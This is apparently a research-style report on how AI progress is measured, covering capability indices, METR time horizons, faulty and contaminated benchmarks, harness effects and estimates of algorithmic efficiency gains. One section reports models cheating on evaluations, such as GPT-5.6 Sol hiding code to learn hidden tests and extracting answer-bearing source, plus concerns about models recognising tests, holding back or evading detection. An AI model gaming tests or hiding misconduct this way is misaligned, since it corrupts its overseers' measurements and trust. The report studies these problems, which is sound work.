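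OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the bend in the index. The estimated date of the bend could easily be wrong by several months because so few models set records, but something besides reasoning models may also have contributed to the bend.

A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, and notes that there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It also warns that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so developers can easily reward a model for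 correct ones during training. Progress may not have sped up as much where checking is harder.

### Can one number describe capability?

A single capability score hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham separately analyzed nearly the same data and found two main factors. One was general capability, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

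The team acknowledges that capability is not one number, but it chose the simplest formula to see whether it would be informative. As evidence that the formula recovers the scores well, it reports an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores among benchmarks with results for more than 40 models. That is good enough to follow the broad trend, but much less useful for tracking one dangerous ability. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. The separate cybersecurity index helps with this, and includes many tests that the general index does not.

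The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. The formula uses a model's average score on each benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions, but those results are unpublished for many benchmarks.

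### The vertical scale

Even if one number could describe capability, equal steps on the scale might not be equal improvements. The y-axis essay compares the problem to measuring intelligence with IQ. Someone with an IQ of 130 will usually outperform someone with an IQ of 115, but it is unclear whether the difference in intelligence between them is the same as between people with IQs of 85 and 100. Claims that progress is speeding up, slowing down or exponential depend on the size of these differences.

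In the Epoch index, the assumed S-shaped curve determines how far apart models are placed. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, moving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and moving from 27% to 88% counts as three. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores just as well but space the models differently. The essay treats this as a fairly minor problem, because other plausible curves would give much the same overall picture.

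Its main objection is that the benchmarks change along with the models. People design them to distinguish between the leading models of the day, so a change in the index could come from the models, the benchmarks or both. The formula can separate these effects only on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data can show which models are better but not by how much.

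This gives the essay another explanation for the apparent acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. A scale weighted towards what the newest models do best will exaggerate their lead. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of benchmarks from before 2024.

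METR's tasks may have the same problem. Roughly the easiest quarter are single steps in software work, while most of the others are longer projects. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a project of ten such steps, all of which have to succeed, rises from 35% to 60%. The model therefore seems to improve faster once the longer projects determine its score. METR's trend bends at about the point where models move from the single steps to the longer projects. If this explanation is right, the bend in the index and the bend in METR's horizons come from similar flaws and do not confirm each other.

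The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive. Scores on WeirdML, a single benchmark throughout, showed no acceleration. The essay's explanation would predict this, but the result is equally consistent with Epoch AI's explanation. The simulations by Ho and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because they raised benchmark difficulty steadily and did not test a change in the kind of benchmark just as a new kind of model arrives.

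Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a given capability score means, but argue that many uses, including estimates of algorithmic progress, do not require the score to have an intuitive meaning. They add that anyone who distrusts their selection of benchmarks can apply the method to others. Epoch AI goes further, holding that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale and that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion. This view depends on the assumption the essay disputes. Testing it would require a fixed set of questions broad enough to separate models from both before and after 2024.

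METR's scale does have a natural unit, the minute of task length, but a minute may not represent the same amount of capability at every point on the scale. By the essay's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is an increase of about 1.3 doublings. The Epoch index rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the horizon, so the same progress can appear as a nearly straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's.

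### What an index can't separate

None of these measures alone can show how much progress came from better algorithms. For example, Meta released its first LLaMA models on the same day in February 2023, in several sizes and with the same training recipe. In the September 2026 edition of the index, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 96.0 and the 65-billion-parameter model scores 109.7. That difference of nearly 14 points, about a year's progress at the recent frontier rate, came from scale alone.

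To divide the credit, Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k determines how much capability extra compute adds, and b represents the quality of the methods. k cannot be estimated from the capability scores alone. Suppose compute for leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, as it has for notable training runs. If k is 0.1, compute accounts for 0.15 of the 0.55 units gained each year. Better methods account for the other 0.40, equivalent to a more than 50-fold yearly gain in efficiency. If k is 0.3, compute accounts for 0.45 units and the efficiency gain is only about 1.4-fold. Both values fit the same trend in the index. Choosing between them requires separate evidence of how capability changes with compute when methods stay fixed, such as scores from families of models trained with one recipe at several sizes.

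The equation also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models improve partly by using more of it, and the equation would count that improvement in b as if it were a reduction in the training compute needed. Epoch AI notes that developers increased this compute in the same few months that they used more reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards correct answers. Even if the acceleration of 2024 is real, the index can't show how much of it was algorithmic progress.

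## Errors, targeted training and test conditions in benchmark scores

Researchers who combine benchmarks into an index take each score as given. Audits and repeat measurements from 2026 show how poorly a score can reflect the capability it is supposed to measure. Some faults make algorithmic progress look slower than it is and others make it look faster, so the net effect depends on the benchmark and how high its scores already are.

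### Coding tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a change. Hidden tests check that the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else.

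In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why models still failed the rest, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the task description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

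The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model, o3, often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all the others are sound, a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best actual score. The true share of faulty tasks may be higher, because the audit left out the tasks that o3 reliably passed, including any with tests too lax to catch a wrong solution.

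Overly strict tests make progress look slower, especially near the top of the scale. Suppose a new model solves 97% of the sound tasks and its predecessor solved 90%. If the highest possible score is 83.6%, the measured score rises from 75% to 81%, a gain of about 6 points instead of 7. But the S-shaped formula behind the capability indices assumes a ceiling of 100%, so from these two scores alone it would show only about a quarter of the real improvement.

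OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these, or 27.4% of all 731 tasks, and human engineers confirmed 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate that about 30% of all the tasks are broken omits any faults the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of every task, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's estimate covers a broader category because it also includes tasks with tests that were too lax.

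The best score, 80.3%, is too high for all the broken tasks to be impossible. A model that failed all 249 tasks the engineers rejected could score at most 65.9%, so the best model must have passed at least 105 of them. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the model also passed at least about 36 with some other main fault. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

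A model may also have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories. Copied fixes and lax tests make progress look faster, but overly strict tests make it look slower, so a single error rate can't show which effect was larger.

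### Errors in FrontierMath

Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath covered the whole benchmark, including problems that models had already solved. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. The final figure, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

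Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors had therefore mostly made models look weaker than they were. For example, several models had correctly answered one public problem as printed, but the printed question was wrong.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from the consultancy Digital Applied, gives GPT-5.5 a Tier 4 score of about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. That is possible but unlikely. GPT-5.5 would have gone from about 17 correct answers on the 48 private problems to about 30 on the 41 that remained. Only 12 problems were corrected, so they could explain nearly all of that rise only if the model had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards. Other differences between the runs probably contributed.

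Uncorrected errors in a benchmark lead to an underestimate of progress. Comparing an old model's score on the uncorrected version with a new model's score on the corrected one leads to an overestimate, because part of the increase comes from the correction.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when a model was trained on its questions or answers. OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

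OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much of it. All three models reproduced exact details of some task descriptions or fixes. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix.

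This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points they gained from it. The 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the increase in the best score over six months. Contamination could therefore explain a gain of that size, although earlier models may also have solved some of these tasks because of contamination.

Contamination makes progress look faster when newer models have been trained on more of a test than older ones. This is a particular problem for estimates of catch-up progress, because a small model trained on the answers can match the score of an older, larger model and appear to have the same capability with far less compute. If all the models have been trained on the test equally often, their scores may all be too high, but the trend may change little.

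A controlled check for contamination would compare scores on public questions with scores on new ones of equal difficulty. FrontierMath allows a similar comparison. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI's models had a larger lead over other companies' models on the 28 than on the 20, that would suggest contamination. But each withheld problem is worth five percentage points of the score on that set, so only a large difference would be noticeable.

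Comparisons with new tests are harder to interpret. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported the same day that the best AI system had solved 6 out of 10 previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof. First Proof requires written proofs, while a FrontierMath problem needs only a final answer that a computer can check. Nobody has shown that the two sets are equally difficult either, so the gap between the scores does not measure contamination.

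### One model, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize runs the benchmark, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the same private games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices.

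| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information they carry between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra chooses which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses a long history into a summary. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better with reasoning effort turned off than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

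OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the cause was the official harness, which deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same effect.

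Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison itself, points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, still a very large improvement. The other 37 points of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

An older model might also have scored much higher with a different harness, the software around the model. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its harness raised the score of Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is the vendor's own result and needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, much of the difference between the best scores of July and September came from harnesses.

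A better harness is an improvement in method, but developers can add it to a model they have already trained. If only the newest models get one, the results exaggerate how much more efficient training has become. A generic harness can make the results understate that gain by leaving out information that a model has learned to rely on.

Less visible changes to a test can also affect comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the organization allowed models ten times as many tokens per problem because they kept running out. It reran only some recent, strong models. Scores from the smaller allowance may be too low by comparison, which would make progress look faster than it was.

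### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

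The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The new model therefore seems to show no progress since February under the usual rule, but a very large jump under the most generous one.

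Counting cheating as failure understates progress if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success overstates progress, because finding an answer key takes different skills from doing the work. If newer models cheat more often, the choice affects the trend as well as the latest score. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), an AI-generated news item, gives the earlier GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. The source is weak, but its figures would put the gap at about 2.3-fold, compared with 24-fold for Sol.

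METR considers none of its three figures for Sol robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, partly because of benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly because of the long-term trend. This may be a sensible judgement about one model, but it can't serve as evidence that the trend continued, because METR reached it partly by assuming that the trend did.

METR also observed Sol reasoning about the test environment. A model that recognises a test could raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring, or lower it by holding back. METR's report does not estimate either effect. METR warns that if later models show much less misconduct, they may have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating would count as success and inflate the horizon even under METR's usual rule.

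### Too few long tasks

The intervals are also wide because excluding Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs results on tasks that the model can complete and on harder ones that it can't.

The same shortage affected models that had cheated less. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little basis for an upper limit. At a doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. The shortage can hide a real acceleration or create a false one, and Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

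In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's additions included longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. These figures are provisional because Faisal took them from another news outlet, but they suggest that the trend did not stall in June.

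### Training for tasks that are easy to check

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar tasks, even if they never see the test itself. The model does get better at those tasks, but it may not improve at other work. Coding and mathematics are especially suited to this kind of training because their answers can be checked automatically, and most benchmarks also rely on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

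METR's November update included some tasks without a simple right answer. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America took this account from *MIT Technology Review*. Two tasks are too few to show how fast models' judgement is improving, but they show that models with a long time horizon on coding tasks can still do poorly at the less structured parts of research.

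Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where employees choose which tasks to give a model. They may attempt harder work as models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Still, a trend based only on checkable tasks probably overstates progress in work that developers can't reward automatically.

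### How long benchmarks last

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores 18 months after publishing the benchmark. Three harder tests went from low scores to high ones in even less time:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, autumn 2025) | 88% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | about 8 months |
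| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.4% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | about 5 months |

Known faults affect the first two series, but they cannot explain all of the rise in FrontierMath scores. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored about 44% on the new version, half of Claude Fable 5's score.

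As a benchmark saturates, further progress looks slower than it is, and any faulty questions make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Replacing it with a much harder benchmark at first makes progress look faster than it is, because each additional solution changes a low score by a large proportion. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), so solving one more would raise its score by half.

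## Efficiency estimates for models released since 2023

Capability scores have faults, but researchers can combine them with release dates and compute estimates in two ways to work out how quickly training has become more efficient.

The simpler way to estimate efficiency gains is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. The slope shows how fast the compute requirement fell. This method requires few assumptions, but the line often passes through only a handful of models. The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time, then calculate the reduction in compute from the fitted constants. This can use more of the data, but it gives a wrong answer if the assumed relationship is wrong. For recent language models, the central estimates of the efficiency gain range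 from below 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

### The calculation from capability scores

Ho and colleagues tried both methods on the capability scores that they had built from 38 benchmarks. Their main estimate starts from their equation for capability and training compute, C = k ln F + b, in which k reflects the value of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. Solving for compute gives:

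F = exp((C − b)/k)

If better methods raise b by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

To find k, the team needed models that differed in scale but not in method. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Within each family, the team plotted capability against the logarithm of compute and measured the slope, which averaged 0.168 across the three. Using this value, the team calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among those that set records for capability. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The same figures imply that better methods would add about 0.3 units of capability a year on a fixed compute budget, compared with the 0.55 units a year that the leading models gained.

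The answer changes a great deal if k comes from one family instead of all three:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A smaller k raises the estimate both by attributing more of the observed progress to better methods and by making a given rise in b equivalent to more compute. If b had risen by 0.297 a year in every case, the range would have been about 4 to 12. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

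They also estimated k from all the models with known compute, without separating them into families. This gave a k of 0.22 and a yearly gain of only 2.7 times. They expect this k to be too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the slope includes the effect of both. When they added the release date to the regression, the estimated gain rose to 20 times a year (95% interval 7 to 40), which implies a k of about 0.12. Because compute rose over time, the regression can't reliably separate the effect of compute from that of release date.

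As a check, the team fitted lines through the models that used the least training compute in each of ten narrow ranges of capability. The median efficiency gain was about 10-fold a year, but individual lines gave gains from 2-fold to 400-fold. Some of this spread comes from short gaps between releases. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

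### Scher's catch-up estimate

Aaron Scher based the main result of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, December 2025) on fitted lines. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He set a threshold every five points on the index. For each threshold, he identified the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before it, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute.

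The median of the twelve slopes was a 16-fold gain per year, so the compute needed halved every 2.9 months. Scher's subjectively weighted mean was 57-fold per year, which he rounds to 60. He gave no weight to the three highest thresholds that had a slope, where each line joined only two models.

Much of the gap between the median of 16 and the weighted mean of 60 comes from the threshold at 45 points. Its line covers less than seven months of 2025 and implies a saving of roughly 300-fold over that period, or 30,000-fold over a full year. The median is the better summary because removing this threshold would leave it at about 16 but lower the weighted mean to about 25.

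Scher tested how much each model affected his lines by removing models one at a time. At eight of the nine thresholds included in the mean, the rate stayed at about 8× a year or more whichever model he removed. The ninth threshold had only three models, and removing one lowered the rate to as little as 1.2× a year.

Scher checked this trend against the Qwen comparison described earlier. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10²³. At 57 times a year, a reduction of that size should take 7.1 months, and the newer model came out 7.5 months after the older one. Its longer answers gave it part of its advantage, but they can't explain the whole reduction, because the two base models (the versions before post-training) also scored about the same. This is only one pair, and Scher picked it partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency.

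### The objections to Scher's estimate

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper on capability scores with Ho, challenged the result in the comments on Scher's post, arguing that it depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He thought their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model at the same level would look like a breakthrough. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with what Epoch AI estimates was far less compute. When Scher removed both models, the weighted mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about their importance, though he thought the mean had fallen a lot for the removal of two data points.

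Shah's other objections are harder to answer. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for benchmarks, and contamination tends to grow as a test gets older. Reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, which a count of training compute leaves out. All three effects make catch-up look faster than it is. Scher concedes that the index favours recent models, because it includes many tasks that require using software tools, and hardly any developers trained for such tasks two years earlier.

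Missing data could bias the result in either direction. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. Because there is no good estimate of o1's compute, Scher's line starts with Grok 3 and is probably too steep. Shah thinks leaving out proprietary models usually makes progress look slower.

The two men disagreed less about the future. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Both predicted the least compute that would produce a score of 65 by 29 September 2026:

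| Forecaster | Predicted training compute | Saving over the year | 80% interval for the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 13 times | about 4 to 60 |

Shah expects the compute needed for a benchmark score to fall faster than the compute needed for the underlying capability, but he agreed that an estimate of 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress. This is the best-supported conclusion of the exchange. Settling the forecasts would require scoring new models on the 2025 version of the index, because its benchmarks change over time.

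### How much reasoning training added

Scher's data include the first reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this innovation alone in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores, then used it to compare o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built o1 from.

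On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the gain was about ninefold. Across this test and two mathematics tests, the gains were generally around tenfold, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute. A similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the gain at a factor of between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

The gain made the models more expensive to run. In extended thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg compared results with the mode on and off, and attributed the gain about equally to the new training and the extra thinking. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3, since the two factors multiply.

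About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Tasks such as creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken gained little, while competition mathematics gained a lot. The estimates also depend on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For instance, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

A one-time tenfold gain from a single innovation can raise the average yearly rate considerably. If pre-training efficiency triples each year, it improves 9-fold in two years. A single tenfold gain from reasoning in the same period would bring the total to 90-fold, or about 9.5 times a year. In this illustration, a steady pre-training rate of 3 times a year is compatible with a measured rate near 10, at least for tasks that benefit from reasoning. The higher rate would last only if developers kept finding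 innovations of similar size.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

A comparison over five years suggests slower progress. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) used the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among non-reasoning GPT models to convert this gap into an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, which compounds to about 30 to 3,000 times over five years.

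The newer model's design helps explain how it gets more from the same compute. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, it has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for any one token. Each token therefore takes little compute, so the model can process much more text with the same total.

Holding compute equal avoids one large source of error, but the result comes from only one pair of models and one test. MMLU may understate the gain because strong models score close to the maximum. If OpenAI used a larger model to produce training data for gpt-oss-20b, the comparison overstates the gain because it leaves out the compute used for that larger model.

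### Ho's review of the estimates

In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence for the Epoch AI newsletter. Besides the studies above, he included a figure of 3 times a year that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derived partly from METR's time horizons. He also listed an informal estimate from Anthropic's safety policy, which gives no reasoning for it. The main estimates are:

| Source | Stage of training | Efficiency gain | Range |
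|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2012 to 2023 | Pre-training | 3 times a year | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, capability scores with k from three families | Mostly pre-training | 6 times a year | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, regression on compute and date | Mostly pre-training | 20 times a year | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, lines | Mostly pre-training | 10 times a year | 2 to 400 |
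| Scher, median of lines | Mostly pre-training | 16 times a year | 2 to 200, around his forecast of 20 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3 times a year | 2 to 40 |
| Anthropic | Post-training | 3 times a year | not given |
| Ho and Berg | Reasoning training | about 10 times, once | 1 to 100 for Claude |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, others show the spread between separate results, and Scher's is a personal judgement.

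Ho's own best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is a 10-fold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from one day to the next. Several of the studies use Epoch AI's compute estimates, so their results are not fully independent.

Ho also tested his guess by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency grows 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's training should be about a million times as efficient. He finds a gain that large hard to believe from algorithms alone, because the two designs are not that different. He suggests that better data account for much of it, and that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs.

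Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 4.5 times a year for the tasks that matter in practice, such as writing software without help. This too is a judgement rather than a calculation. It is based on the view that developers had shifted from reducing loss to improving performance on tasks, so the older loss-based estimate of 3 times a year missed some of the gains. According to the post, a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the methods of 2025 would not be much worse than o3.

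The Redwood post also questions whether all data work should count as algorithmic progress. A developer can reuse a better web page filter in every training run. Paying people to build thousands of training tasks is closer to buying chips, because each new task costs money and a competitor can't copy it just by learning the idea. If much of the recent gain came from purchased data, capabilities may spread to poorer developers more slowly than the measured rates suggest.

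### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher's lines measure catch-up progress, while the main estimate by Ho and colleagues tracks the methods behind record-setting models, so it is closer to frontier progress. When Ho and colleagues instead looked at the models with the best methods for their compute, whether or not they set records, their estimate rose from 6× to 9× a year.

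Researchers also disagree about whether to include distilled models. Ho and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis because a student model's training compute leaves out the compute used for its teacher. Scher includes them, arguing that developers who are catching up will use whatever models already exist. Including them makes sense for estimating how soon others can match a capability, provided that they have access to a suitable teacher.

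The main estimate by Ho and colleagues changed little when they excluded distilled models, rising from a factor of about 5 a year to 6. But this test is weak, because developers often don't disclose distillation. Even o3, a frontier model when it appeared, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Distillation is only one source of uncounted compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that generating synthetic data and training models to reason can also use a lot of compute. If a model matches an older one with a tenth of the recorded compute, but its developer used the same amount again to generate training data, the true saving is fivefold rather than tenfold.

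Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, so he thinks leaving out post-training compute hardly matters. The omission may matter more for the newest models. OpenAI reported using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and Redwood Research guesses that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training.

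Even pre-training compute is often a guess. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relies on a website's estimates of the parameter counts and training tokens of large proprietary models, because no other source was found. Errors distort trend lines especially badly, because the method selects the models that seem to have used the least compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an efficiency gain of about 200 times a year, partly because of mistaken estimates for two models.

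### Evidence from later in 2026

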